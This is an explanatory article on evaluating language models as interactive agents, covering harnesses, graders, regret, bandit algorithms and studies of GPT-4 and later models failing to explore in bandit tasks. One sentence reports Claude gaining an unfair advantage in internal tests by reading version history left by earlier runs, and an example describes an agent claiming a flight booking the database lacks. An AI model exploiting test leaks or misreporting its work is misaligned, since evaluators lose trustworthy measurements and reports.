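# Evaluating language models as interactive agents: benchmarks for sequential decisions

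## What an interactive benchmark measures

An interactive benchmark tests a language model by having it act instead of answer a question. The model reads a description of a situation, picks an action, sees the result and picks again, for dozens or thousands of steps. A fixed rule then scores the whole episode. The situation can be a row of slot machines described in words, a text adventure, a puzzle game without instructions, a customer-service desk or a small simulated business.

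Most early tests of language models gave the model one prompt and checked its one response. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic for people who build such tests, calls these single-turn evaluations and notes that multi-turn tests have become more common as models have improved. A single-turn score depends on what the model knows and can work out from the prompt, while an interactive score also depends on what information the model gathers during the test.

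### The loop of observation, action and feedback

A language model only produces text, so other software has to turn that text into actions. The model and this software together make up the agent. The environment is a program that receives the agent's action, updates its own state and returns an observation, sometimes with a numerical reward, where higher is better. A run is one complete attempt at one task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) represents a run as a single chain of messages: the opening prompt, the model's first response, the environment's reply, the model's second response, and so on. In the simplest design, the model reads the whole chain so far before each new response. The agent's third action therefore becomes part of the input for its fourth, whereas a wrong answer to question 3 of a quiz doesn't change question 4.

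Mistakes can therefore accumulate over a long task. If a task has 100 steps and every step has to be right, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes the task in 37 per cent of runs. At 99.9 per cent, it finishes in 90 per cent of runs. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) stresses that a seemingly trivial gain in single-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of task an agent can complete. In this example, the longest task that the agent finishes at least half the time grows from about 70 steps to about 700.

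The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is probably wrong. According to the same paper, past errors in a model's output raise the chance of later ones. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and expects more uneven results, with some runs going well and others failing badly. Errors also do less damage in some tasks, because the agent can notice and repair them or because they waste only a single step.

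An agent's actions also determine what data it gets. An agent that never opens a door never learns what was behind it, and nothing in its own record will show that it missed anything. Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) point out in *EVOLVE* that, unlike in prediction, a model that makes decisions sees the reward only for the actions it takes. Two agents in the same environment can therefore end up with quite different evidence, and the one with the worse evidence may still reason about it without error.

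An agent may act differently each time it attempts the same task. Models usually pick each next word partly by chance, and a small early difference changes everything they read afterwards. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this by running each of their agent set-ups ten times through SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that an agent has to fix, for a total of 60,000 runs. An unchanged agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across passes, depending on the set-up. Runs typically diverged early, often within the first few per cent of the text, and then followed different strategies. Setting the models' randomness to zero did not help, because rounding and the way servers group requests still vary. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test built on professional office software, found the widest spread on complex tasks that cross several applications, and attributes this to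 more decision points giving an early difference more chances to grow. If two agents have each made only one pass, a two-point lead may be due to chance.

### The parts a designer has to fix

An agent's score on an interactive benchmark depends on what the designers let it observe, which actions they allow, and what feedback they give. Designers sometimes show the agent more than they intend. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the version history left by earlier runs. The allowed actions may be a short menu or any text at all, and feedback may arrive after every step, only at the end, or never.

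Changing only the horizon, the number of steps in a run, can reverse the ranking of two agents. Exploring uses up steps early but improves later choices, so a short horizon favours an agent that settles quickly on a decent option, and a long one favours an agent that explores first.

The harness is the software around the model. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lists its jobs as prompting, tool use, managing what the model reads, and carrying out many steps in a row. A harness that shortens a long history determines which earlier information the model can still use. According to Anthropic's guide, evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. A leaderboard that lists only model names therefore omits part of the system being tested.

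A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides whether the run succeeded. The grader can check what the agent wrote or the final state of the environment, and the two may not match. In Anthropic's example, an agent says at the end that it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the database holds a reservation.

Finally, a score needs a baseline. A score of 47 points is hard to interpret without knowing how many points a random player, a simple algorithm or, where the task suits human players, a person gets.

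### The bandit problem and regret

The bandit problem is the smallest environment in which an agent still has to find things out. Its name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines that look alike but pay differently, and must choose which one to play each turn. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) recount in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* that William Thompson studied the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, and that Herbert Robbins gave it its standard form in 1952. In the clinical version, a doctor must choose a treatment for the next patient while still learning which treatment works.

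*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a problem in which a player has K options, or arms, and T steps. At each step the player picks an arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn at random from that arm's distribution. The distributions never change, and the player doesn't know them. The player sees only the chosen arm's reward, so a player who always picks arm 1 never finds out whether arm 2 is better.

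The player must therefore balance exploration, which means choosing an arm to learn more about it, against exploitation, which means choosing the arm that looks best given what the player already knows. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes collecting informative data and earning high reward as competing goals, and describes the bandit as useful because it isolates this conflict in its simplest form. The player has no map to remember and no plan to carry out, because choosing an arm doesn't change how the machines behave later.

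Total reward is a poor measure of how well someone plays, because some sets of machines are simply more generous than others. The usual remedy is regret, the reward lost compared with always playing the best arm. Write M for the mean reward of the best arm and μ(aₜ) for the mean reward of the arm that the player chose at step t. Cumulative regret over T steps is then

R(T) = Σₜ₌₁ᵀ [M − μ(aₜ)]

The formula uses the arms' true means, not the coins that happened to fall. A player who picks the best arm and gets nothing has lost no regret, and a lucky win on a bad arm still counts as a loss. An equivalent way to get the number is to take each arm's gap to the best arm, multiply it by the number of times the player chose that arm, and add up. (All this presumes payoffs that ignore the player; if an opponent reacts, the best fixed choice would itself have earned something different.)

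For example, *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on a bandit problem with five arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. One arm gives 1 with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4, so each step on a wrong arm lowers the expected total reward by 0.2. Over 100 steps, some simple players perform as follows.

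| Player | Steps on a wrong arm | Regret | Regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best arm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten tries of each arm, then whichever did best | 61 on average | 12.2 | 0.12 |
| A random arm at every step | 80 on average | 16 | 0.16 |
| The same wrong arm throughout | 100 | 20 | 0.20 |

The second row describes what a sensible person might do. Trying each arm ten times takes up half the run and adds 8 points of regret. After so few tries, the 0.6 arm comes out on top only about 58 per cent of the time, with ties broken at random. In the other 42 per cent, the player spends the second half of the run on a wrong arm and loses 10 more points. On average, this method improves on choosing blindly by less than 4 points.

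A player that starts without knowing which choice is best can't match the first row. It has to make some wrong choices to learn, and a fair test can't penalize it for that early regret. But its total regret should grow more slowly over time. If a player is learning, wrong choices become rarer, and regret per step falls towards zero as the horizon grows. Nie and colleagues take this as the mark of a good agent. The random player's regret stays at 0.16 per step however long the run. The ten-tries player improves over a longer run, but only to about 0.084, because it never revises a wrong choice made after the tenth try. To bring regret per step towards zero, a player has to explore more when it has more time to use what it learns.

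Regret is also much less noisy than total reward. Over 100 steps, the best arm yields a total reward of 60 on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. A random player averages 44, with about the same spread, and the ten-tries player just under 48. A designer comparing these two players by total reward would need several dozen runs of each to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference. With a language model, every step of every run is a separate query, so 40 runs of 100 steps require 4,000 queries for a single prompt on a single set of arms. Computing regret from the agent's choices removes the random variation in the rewards themselves, but regret still varies with what the agent happened to see and what it did as a result.

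### Four reference algorithms

A regret of 12 is good or bad only by comparison, and the usual comparison is with algorithms a few lines long.

The greedy algorithm tries each arm once, then always takes the arm with the highest average reward so far. It can abandon the best arm permanently, even though ordinary statistics might seem to recommend acting on the best estimate. Suppose that in the five-armed example the good arm gives a reward of 0 on its single trial and at least one other arm gives 1. The other arm's average will always stay above 0, so the algorithm never tries the good arm again. This happens in 35 per cent of runs. Starting with more trials of each arm makes this failure rarer but, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues note, doesn't rule it out.

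At each step, epsilon-greedy picks an arm at random with a small probability ε and otherwise does what greedy would do. It can't get stuck permanently, but with a constant ε the random choices keep reducing its average reward. With ε at 0.1, an algorithm that has long since identified the best of the five arms still loses 0.016 per step on average, so its regret grows linearly. *Online Learning* (2018) gives the standard remedy, which is to shrink ε over time. Even then, the random choices ignore past results, so an arm that has failed a thousand times gets as many of them as an arm the algorithm has barely tried.

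The upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB, directs its exploration. It tries each arm once and then, at every step, computes an index for each arm a and takes the arm with the highest:

index(a) = average reward of a so far + √(2 ln T / n(a))

Here n(a) is the number of times the algorithm has tried that arm. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large for an arm the algorithm has rarely tried and shrinks with each try. The algorithm can therefore choose an arm because its rewards have been high or because little is known about it, and Slivkins points out that both are good reasons. If the arm turns out to be worse than its index suggested, the new data lower the index.

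The formula above is the textbook one, which suits proofs better than short tests. With a horizon of 100, an arm that the algorithm has tried 20 times still gets a bonus of 0.68, more than three times the gap between the good arm and the bad ones, so the algorithm would spend most of the run on worse arms. Krishnamurthy and colleagues replace 2 ln T with 1, which cuts that bonus to 0.22. They call this a heuristic, and it is a reasonable one, but it means that whether a model is "as good as UCB" depends on which version of UCB it is compared with.

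Thompson sampling, the idea from 1933, explores by controlled guessing. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the version for yes-or-no rewards:

1. For each arm, keep a count of successes S and failures F, both starting at 0.
2. At each step, draw a random number for each arm from the Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that shows how plausible each success rate is, given the counts.
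3. Play the arm with the highest draw.
4. Add 1 to that arm's S or F, according to the result.

An arm's curve is wide at first, so the draws vary a lot, but it narrows with more tries and the draws settle near the arm's true rate. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with three arms. A player has tried the first two a thousand times each, with averages of 0.6 and 0.4, and the third only a handful of times, with an expected value of 0.4. Greedy would stay with the first arm, probably for good. Epsilon-greedy would give the second and third arms equal shares of its random tries. Thompson sampling picks the first arm with probability 0.82, the third with probability 0.18 and the second almost never. These are the probabilities that each arm is the best, given the data.

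The expected regret of both UCB and Thompson sampling grows no faster than √(KT ln T), up to a constant factor. Slivkins also proves that no algorithm can do better than order √(KT) on every bandit, so little room is left for improvement in the worst case. But these guarantees become informative only over horizons much longer than 100 steps. With five arms and 100 steps, √(KT) is about 22, which is more than the worst possible regret in the example, 20. Designers therefore have good reason to run the algorithms on their own test instead of citing the theorems.

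### One score, several causes

Suppose an agent plays the five-armed bandit and ends with a regret of 14, well behind a tuned UCB. It may have explored too little, explored well but failed to settle on the best arm, or lost track of its past results. By step 80, a plain list of past choices and rewards has 79 entries, and the model has to compute five averages from them before it can decide. If the harness supplies the averages and counts, the same model may score better without having become any better at exploring.

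Krishnamurthy and colleagues' set-up for a bandit problem allows five two-way choices in the prompt: whether the arms are buttons or advertisements, whether the text hints at the need to explore, whether the history appears as a list or a summary, whether the model names one arm or gives probabilities, and whether it may reason in writing first. These choices produce 32 versions of the same problem, all with the same odds.

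Prior knowledge also affects the score. If the options are films or items of clothing rather than unlabelled buttons, a model with good guesses about which ones people like needs less exploration to reach the same regret. Using this knowledge is legitimate, since bandit theory has a branch on players who start with some information, and in ordinary use one would want an agent to draw on what it knows. But prior knowledge makes the score a less reliable measure of exploration, especially if the test itself was in the model's training data.

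Averaging over more runs doesn't remove the ambiguity. One agent might pick an arm at random on the first step and keep it, never exploring, while another picks at random on every step, never exploiting. Over many runs, both have an average regret of exactly 16. Only the individual runs show the difference. The first agent has a regret of 0 in a fifth of them and 20 in the rest, while the second agent's regret stays within a point or two of 16 in nearly every run.

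## GPT-4 and the five-armed bandit

In early 2024 nobody had checked systematically whether a general-purpose language model would explore without special training. Other researchers had trained networks to explore by showing them records of bandit algorithms, but such training is laborious and may not carry over to other tasks. Krishnamurthy and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, instead had three existing models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, play a bandit game. Several later studies below reuse their bandit, prompts or statistics.

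### The set-up

The hard bandit is the five-armed one from the previous section, in which one arm gives a reward with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4. The easy bandit has four arms and a gap of 0.5, with probability 0.75 for one arm and 0.25 for the other three. Each run lasted 100 steps. At each step the model received a description of the problem, including the number of steps, and its own history so far, with no other memory, and had to choose an arm.

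The plainest of the 32 prompt designs, called basic in the paper, used buttons and a raw list of past choices, with no hint, probabilities or written reasoning. Each of the five possible changes to it might help. Replacing the buttons with advertisements might cue the model to use bandit algorithms, which websites use to choose adverts. Asking for probabilities might help a model that can work out the right mix of arms but can't randomize. The experimenters also varied the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, between 0 and 1.

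Cost limited the experiments. GPT-3.5 was tested with 48 combinations of prompt and temperature, 20 runs each, which took about 200,000 queries over the two bandits. GPT-4 was roughly ten times as expensive, so it was tested with only ten combinations on the hard bandit, ten runs each, and most of its robustness checks had three runs. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) summarizes the result as one success among 32 prompt designs. That makes the search sound more thorough than it was, because GPT-4 was not tested on most of them.

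### Why reward could not settle it

If an agent never explores but settles on one arm at the start of every run, and that arm is the best one in half of its runs, it earns an average of 60 in those runs and 40 in the others, or 50 overall. This is slightly more than Thompson sampling, which earns about 49 over 100 steps because it uses some of them on worse arms while learning which is best.

The noise is much larger than this difference. The stubborn agent's total has a standard deviation of about 11 points across runs, mostly because it gets stuck on different arms. The standard deviation for Thompson sampling is roughly 6 points. With ten runs of each, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 4 points, while the expected difference is 0.6. Ranking the agents by average reward would put the stubborn agent first a little more than half the time.

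The runs have to be longer, because more runs of the same length would only confirm a small lead for the worse explorer. Over 500 steps, the stubborn agent still averages half of the best arm's advantage, for a total of 250. Thompson sampling reaches about 274, based on the regret Gurjar and colleagues measured for it on a bandit with the same payoffs. But the stubborn agent's total now varies by about 50 points between runs, so detecting the 24-point gap four times out of five would take nearly 40 runs of each player, or about 20,000 queries for a single prompt.

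GPT-4's actual results on the hard bandit had the same problem. The table gives some of them, with reward rescaled so that 0 is the average reward from a wrong arm and 1 is the average from the best arm. The last two columns, explained below, show how evenly the player spread its choices and how often it chose the arm with the best average so far.

| Player, 100 steps | Median reward | Suffix failures | Evenness | Greedy choices |
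|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 | 62% |
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 | 76% |
| Greedy | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 | 100% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 | 52% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt with summary | 0.60 | 60% | 0.07 | 99% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, asked for probabilities | 0.33 | 0% | 0.41 | 45% |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and reasoning | 0.68 | 30% | 0.09 | 93% |
| GPT-4, the same with a second reminder to reason | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 | 69% |

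GPT-4 with the basic prompt earned a higher median reward than Thompson sampling, 0.63 to 0.47. Yet in five of its ten runs, it never chose the best arm in the second half. Thompson sampling failed this way in 1 per cent of 1,000 runs. If GPT-4 had the same underlying failure rate, five or more failures in ten runs would occur in about one in 40 million experiments. Ten runs are therefore enough to show that GPT-4 fails this way more often, though they are far too few to compare rewards here.

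Reporting the median makes the problem worse. Most of GPT-4's runs either found the best arm quickly or rarely chose it, so the median falls in whichever group is larger. If six runs out of ten go well, the median looks excellent and doesn't reflect the other four.

### Two substitute statistics

Since reward was too noisy at a scale they could afford, Krishnamurthy and colleagues looked for signs of failure that show up early. The first is the suffix failure, a run in which the agent never picks the best arm again after a given step. For N runs of T steps each,

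SuffFailFreq(t) = (number of runs with no choice of the best arm from step t to step T) / N

The table uses t = T/2. A longer run won't help an agent that has given the best arm up for good.

On its own this statistic would give full marks to a player who chooses at random. Such a player misses the best arm for 50 steps in a row about once in 70,000 runs. The second statistic catches that kind of player. Write nₐ(t) for the number of times the agent has chosen arm a in the first t steps. Then

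MinFrac(t) = average over runs of [ minₐ nₐ(t) / t ]

Evenness in the table is the share of choices that went to the least-chosen arm, multiplied by the number of arms K. It runs from 0, when the agent has left some arm untouched, to 1, when it has played all arms equally often. A random player gets about 0.74 after 100 steps, because one arm always lags behind by chance. An agent that learns drops the bad arms, so its evenness falls over time. When GPT-4 had to give probabilities instead of naming an arm, its evenness stayed flat over 200 steps, and its reward was clearly lower than that of the algorithms. The paper calls this a uniform-like failure.

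Neither statistic measures a loss directly, so GPT-4 may just have been playing a short game well. The prompt told it how many steps it had, and with only 100, giving up on an arm after a few bad results can be sensible. Even a perfect player would sometimes abandon the best arm for good. The best evidence against this explanation is a separate experiment with 500 steps and 20 runs, again with the basic prompt. More than 60 per cent of those runs still ended in suffix failure, and this time average reward fell well behind that of the algorithms. GPT-4 had five times as long to benefit from exploring but didn't explore enough to do so. This answers the objection only for the basic prompt, since no other failing prompt got a run that long.

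### The prompt that worked

One prompt combination for GPT-4 avoided both failures. It presented the arms as buttons, gave a hint about the task, summarized each arm's count and average, set the temperature to 0, and asked for written reasoning. GPT-4 tended not to reason in writing when asked only once, so the prompt repeated the request at the end of every query. Suffix failures occurred in three runs in ten without the repetition and in none with it.

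Zero failures in ten runs is only weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that fails a quarter of the time would still get through ten runs without failing about 6 per cent of the time, and this was the best of ten combinations. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore tested it again in 40 runs of 200 steps, alongside a version that differed only in showing the raw list of past choices instead of the summary. Suffix failures occurred in one run (3 per cent) with the summary and five (12 per cent) with the list.

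The results for the two prompts are weaker evidence of a fundamental difference in behaviour than the paper suggests. If both prompts had the same true failure rate, the raw list would still do at least this much worse about one time in ten. The comparison with the algorithms is stronger evidence. UCB failed in 2 per cent of runs, and at that rate five failures in 40 would happen roughly one time in a thousand. So GPT-4 with the raw list explored worse than a good algorithm, and probably worse than GPT-4 with the summary.

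Reward was still misleading at 200 steps. Median reward was higher with the list (0.65) than with the summary (0.54), and the greedy algorithm scored slightly higher than Thompson sampling (0.60 to 0.59), even though 47 per cent of the greedy algorithm's runs had suffix failures.

One can read the success as good news, since it means that GPT-4 could explore when the prompt was right. Krishnamurthy and colleagues lean towards the gloomier reading. With five buttons, the harness can easily compute five averages. With thousands of options, or with circumstances that change at every step, deciding what to put in the summary is a hard problem in itself, and whoever solves it has done part of the agent's work. (Later work on BanditBench tries other ways of presenting the history.)

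### Too greedy or too random?

With a summary and no reasoning, GPT-4 was greedy, taking the arm with the best average 99 per cent of the time. With the basic prompt, it made greedy choices in only 52 per cent of steps, fewer than Thompson sampling, but still got stuck in half its runs. Step-by-step traces show it staying with a single arm for long stretches. It seems to have been more persistent than greedy, often sticking with an arm that didn't look best.

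To find out using fewer resources, the experimenters tested single decisions. They generated 50 histories of 30 steps each, showed them to GPT-3.5 and to the algorithms, and recorded how often each chose the best-looking arm and how often the least-tried one. However, the right choice depends on where the history came from, which complicates the test. UCB chose the least-tried arm 46 per cent of the time on histories from a random player, but only 9 per cent of the time on its own histories. This makes sense because a random player neglects arms by accident, whereas UCB usually has a reason to avoid the arms it rarely tries.

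Because the reference algorithms' behaviour varies this much, a single-step test can pick out only extreme behaviour. One GPT-3.5 prompt looked too greedy and another too random. Two others, including the basic prompt, fell within the algorithms' range, although both failed over full runs. The test also can't detect persistence, which shows only over a full run.

### Knowing the right arm and choosing it

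Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked further into the causes by counting how many arms Google's small open Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, tried. On bandits with ten arms and 50 steps, the smallest model tried 40 per cent of the arms on average when it reasoned in writing, and the two larger ones tried 65 per cent. Without written reasoning, all three tried about a quarter. The models tried few new arms after the first ten steps.

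The models had different biases. When the experimenters filled the history with repetitions of one action, the smallest model copied the most frequent action 96 per cent of the time, regardless of its reward. The largest did so only 14 per cent of the time, but strongly favoured the best arm among those it had already tried.

In the most striking test, the 27-billion-parameter model had to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each arm's index, and act on the result. The paper reports that 87 per cent of the model's calculations identified the right arm (the detailed breakdown adds up to about 90). In 58 per cent of all decisions, the model calculated correctly but then chose the best of the arms it had already tried. It calculated correctly and followed the result in only 22 per cent, so fewer than one in four correct calculations led to the right action. Schmied and colleagues call this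 the knowing-doing gap.

By the paper's definitions, the greedy choice and the right one can differ only while the arm with the highest index is still untried. The gap therefore consists of cases where the model correctly calculated that it should try a new arm but didn't do so. Consistent with this, performance improved a lot when the harness made the models try every arm once at the start, so they were better at using information than at seeking it.

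Reinforcement training lowered regret in two studies, but they disagree about whether it improved exploration. Schmied and colleagues rewarded the smallest model for what it earned on bandits, and its coverage rose by 12 per cent. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), models with 3 and 7 billion parameters had more suffix failures after training than before, and chose the best arm either almost always or almost never. The two findings may be compatible, because a model can try more arms early on and still abandon the best one too soon. They show that regret over a few hundred steps can fall while exploration gets worse.

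### People in the same bandits

The algorithms are a demanding standard. *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead compares language models with people, using existing records of human play and giving the models the same tasks. In the first task, 45 people played a series of two-armed bandits for ten steps each. In the second, 31 people played a four-armed bandit for 300 steps while the arms' average payoffs drifted, so an arm someone had rightly dropped could later become the best.

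To compare strategies as well as scores, the study fitted a formula to each player's choices:

P(choose arm k) ∝ exp( β [ Q(k) + φ S(k) + ρ I(k) ] )

Q(k) is the player's estimated payoff for arm k, S(k) is the uncertainty of that estimate, and I(k) is 1 if the player chose the same arm last time and 0 otherwise. A low β means more random exploration. A high φ means directed exploration, in which the player seeks out arms because their payoffs are uncertain, as UCB does. A high ρ means the player tends to repeat its previous choice.

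People mix random and directed exploration. Language models moved towards the same mix when they were prompted to reason or had been trained to, as DeepSeek-R1 was. On the two-armed task, these models reached human levels of both kinds of exploration. On the drifting task, their directed exploration was less effective than people's, although reasoning brought their regret close to the human level in some conditions.

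The two-armed result is less impressive than it may appear, because the typical gap between the arms was about 3.6 times the standard deviation of a single payoff, so trying each arm once was usually enough to identify the better one. In the hard five-armed bandit, the gap is only 0.4 times the standard deviation. The drifting task is the better test of exploration because a player has to keep checking the arms, and people kept their lead on that task.

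Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated gathering evidence from using it. One of four buttons lit up red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. Players had between 2 and 15 presses, which earned nothing, and then had to identify the 90 per cent button. An optimal player succeeds in 67.8 per cent of games. People succeeded in about 61 per cent, the same as the best language models, including GPT-5 mini.

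The study then measured how often an agent would have succeeded if an ideal reasoner had drawn the conclusion from the agent's own presses. This splits each agent's shortfall into a part due to poor presses and a part due to poor conclusions. On average, extended reasoning reduced the shortfall from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but the shortfall from poor presses by only 3.0. Several models drew conclusions at least as well as people did, but every model chose its presses worse than people did. The parallel with Schmied and colleagues is close but not exact, because the best policy in this task is to keep pressing the button that currently looks most likely, so a player who did badly wasn't necessarily neglecting untried options.

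### The same odds in different words

The wording of the prompt affects a language model's choices but not UCB's. On the easy bandit, with the same odds in both cases, GPT-4 had no suffix failures in 27 runs when the options were described as buttons and seven in 27 when they were described as advertisements.

The wording of one sentence in the prompt can change how much a model explores. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) told models to maximize reward either by pulling the arm with the highest chance of success or by "finding out" which arm that was. With the first wording, GPT-4 and other models of its generation often committed early to a worse arm. With the second, they explored more, and GPT-4 had the lowest regret of the models. On two-armed bandits, GPT-4 with the second wording kept up with the standard algorithms when the arms' chances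 of success differed by 0.4 or more, but it struggled when they differed by 0.2, the gap in the hard five-armed bandit.

The names of the arms matter even more. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) adapted the prompt that had worked best for GPT-4 and gave it to three newer models on a three-armed bandit. They scaled regret so that always choosing the worst arm scores 1. With meaningless labels such as "f4tjo5" and no noise in the payoffs, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored about 0.16, compared with 0.15 for UCB. When they labelled the worst arm "Highest" and the best one "Lowest" in a version about recommending clothes, Qwen3-32B's regret rose to 0.90, and that of OLMo-3.1-32B, another open model, rose to 1.00. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a lower regret of 0.22, but this reached 0.56 when the misleading labels drew on knowledge about clothes.

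Trusting a label at first is reasonable, since labels are usually informative. But the rewards had no noise, so trying each of the other arms once would have revealed which was best, and OLMo's regret of 1.00 means that it never did this. Subtracting 100 points from every payoff, which made all the rewards negative, led the models to explore much more, even though the best arm and its margin stayed the same. The models apparently treated a positive reward as a sign of success.

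### Retests on newer models

Small open models still fail the original test. Gurjar and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on a bandit with the same payoffs, with 20 runs of 500 steps per setting. At temperatures 0 and 0.7, suffix failures occurred in 90 per cent of runs, and the model chose the best arm in exactly 10 per cent of steps. Those figures are what we would see if the model chose one arm throughout each run and that arm happened to be the best one in two of the 20 runs. Raising the temperature to 1.5 eliminated suffix failures and cut regret from 90 to 35, compared with 26 for Thompson sampling. A harness that had the model list several candidate actions and then chose among them, more randomly early on than later, reduced regret to 29.

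Among small models, size doesn't reliably predict performance. *TextBandit* (2025) asked for answers without reasoning. Qwen3-4B chose the best arm 89 per cent of the time, while the larger Qwen3-8B, which repeatedly tried to reason anyway, chose it only 38 per cent of the time. Models also explore poorly outside bandit problems. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), models searched for the highest point of a hidden curve, among other tasks, and simple explore-then-exploit programs consistently beat them. Qwen2.5-7B often found a local peak early and spent most of its remaining queries around it.

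No one seems to have published a rerun of the five-armed bandit on the leading models of late 2026. These models probably would not fail it the way GPT-4 did, but the closest evidence comes from different tasks and is mixed.

These models handle finished records well. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) gave 11 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the success counts of two tools over hundreds of past runs and asked which to use next. When their notes contained nothing relevant, the models chose the worse tool only 0.4 per cent of the time, even just after the better one had failed by chance. The figure rose to 11.6 per cent when the notes contained a lesson that the same model had written about that failure, though Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were among the less affected. This tests exploitation, because the record already contains everything the agent needs.

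Language models have more trouble gathering the data. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, simulated a laboratory in which an agent has 60 noisy measurements to find a good protein variant among 160,000 candidates, most of which don't work. The agent can use each measurement to test a new candidate or retest a promising one. On an artificial set of candidates, simple scripted strategies used between 24 and 38 per cent of their measurements on repeats. Claude Opus 4.7 used 75 per cent and DeepSeek V3.1 91 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14 per cent and often relied on a single lucky reading. GPT-6.1 Sol came closest to the scripts, at 44 per cent. All five models tested made a worse final pick than the simplest script. On one of two sets of real protein data, GPT-6.1 Sol beat every script, though its lead is uncertain.

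Unlike in a plain bandit, the agent here has to think up its own options, and the environment rejects most of them. This may explain why a remedy that worked for GPT-4 did little here. Karim and Keon gave a running summary of each candidate's readings, much like the one in GPT-4's successful prompt, to the three models that repeated too much. The models' share of repeats changed by at most five percentage points. A list of untried candidates reduced the repeats in all three.

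## BanditBench: bandit problems in words and with context

Krishnamurthy and colleagues used only yes-or-no rewards and at most five arms, so their result might depend on those details. BanditBench, a suite by Nie and colleagues, varies both. It has 16 plain bandits and two in which the best choice depends on whom the agent is serving.

The plain bandits vary in four ways, with two options for each. They have 5 or 20 arms. The arms have either meaningless names, such as "Video AA", or the names of invented clothes, such as "Supreme Sylvan Sandals", but the names are unrelated to the rewards. The reward is either 1 or 0, or a number drawn from a bell curve, and each kind of reward has an easy and a hard version.

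With yes-or-no rewards, the best arm leads the others by 0.5 in the easy version and by 0.2 in the hard one. With continuous rewards, the noise has a spread of 1 in the easy version and 3 in the hard one. The environment draws the arms' true means from a bell curve with the same spread, so the gaps between arms grow along with the noise. The "hard" version therefore only scales up the rewards, and a player who ignores that scale would find the two versions equally difficult.

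### Building the film rewards

In a contextual bandit, the agent receives some information before each choice, and the best arm depends on it. A doctor faces this problem when a treatment suits some patients and not others. At each step in BanditBench, the agent sees a new user's age, sex, occupation and county, and recommends one of 10 or 30 films. Its choice doesn't affect which user comes next, so the task still requires no planning.

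The environment needs a reward for every pairing of user and film, but real people rate only some films. Nie and colleagues start from MovieLens, a public dataset with about a million ratings by 6,040 users, and construct the rewards as follows:

1. Keep the 10 or 30 films with the most ratings, and arrange the ratings in a table P with a row for each user and a column for each film.
2. Approximate the table by a product of three smaller ones, P ≈ UΣVᵀ, using a standard method called singular value decomposition and keeping only its five largest components. Each user i now has five numbers, uᵢ, and each film j has five numbers, vⱼ. The diagonal table Σ holds the weight of each component.
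3. Set the reward for recommending film j to user i to uᵢᵀΣvⱼ. In other words, multiply each of the user's numbers by the film's matching number and the component's weight, and add up the five products.

This is called a low-rank approximation, because a few numbers per user and per film replace the whole table. Suppose there were two components instead of five, and the weighted numbers were 6 and 5 for film A and 2 and 10 for film B. A user with the numbers 0.5 and 0.2 would give A a rating of 4 and B a rating of 3. A user with 0.1 and 0.4 would give A 2.6 and B 4.2.

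The prompt includes the user's five numbers but not the films' numbers, so the agent has to learn five numbers for each film. That makes 50 numbers with 10 films and 150 with 30. A run lasts 200 steps, so with 30 films the agent sees fewer than seven rewards per film on average.

The reference algorithm is LinUCB, a version of UCB for contextual bandits. It fits a linear regression for each film and adds a bonus that is larger for users unlike those who have already received that film. Nie and colleagues made the rewards exactly linear in the user's numbers because LinUCB assumes this. This makes LinUCB hard to beat here, but its lead would probably be smaller on a real film service, where no formula fits people's tastes exactly.

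### How much history is enough?

The harness has to turn the agent's past into text. BanditBench includes the two forms that GPT-4 received, the raw history and a summary of each arm's average and count. Nie and colleagues call a form of text φ sufficient if

lim_{T→∞} [ min over players who see φ of R(T)/T − min over players who see everything of R(T)/T ] = 0

Here R(T) is expected regret over T steps. The formula means that the best possible player who reads only this text eventually loses no more per step than the best possible player with the full record. Strictly, the formula uses an infimum, since there may be no single best player.

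This is a weak requirement. A text that recorded only every tenth step would meet it, since a good algorithm would still find the best arm. But the search would take about ten times as long, which could ruin a run of 200 steps. The definition also assumes the best possible reader, so a text can meet it even if a language model can't use it well. For example, the raw history is sufficient by definition, but GPT-4 mostly explored badly with it.

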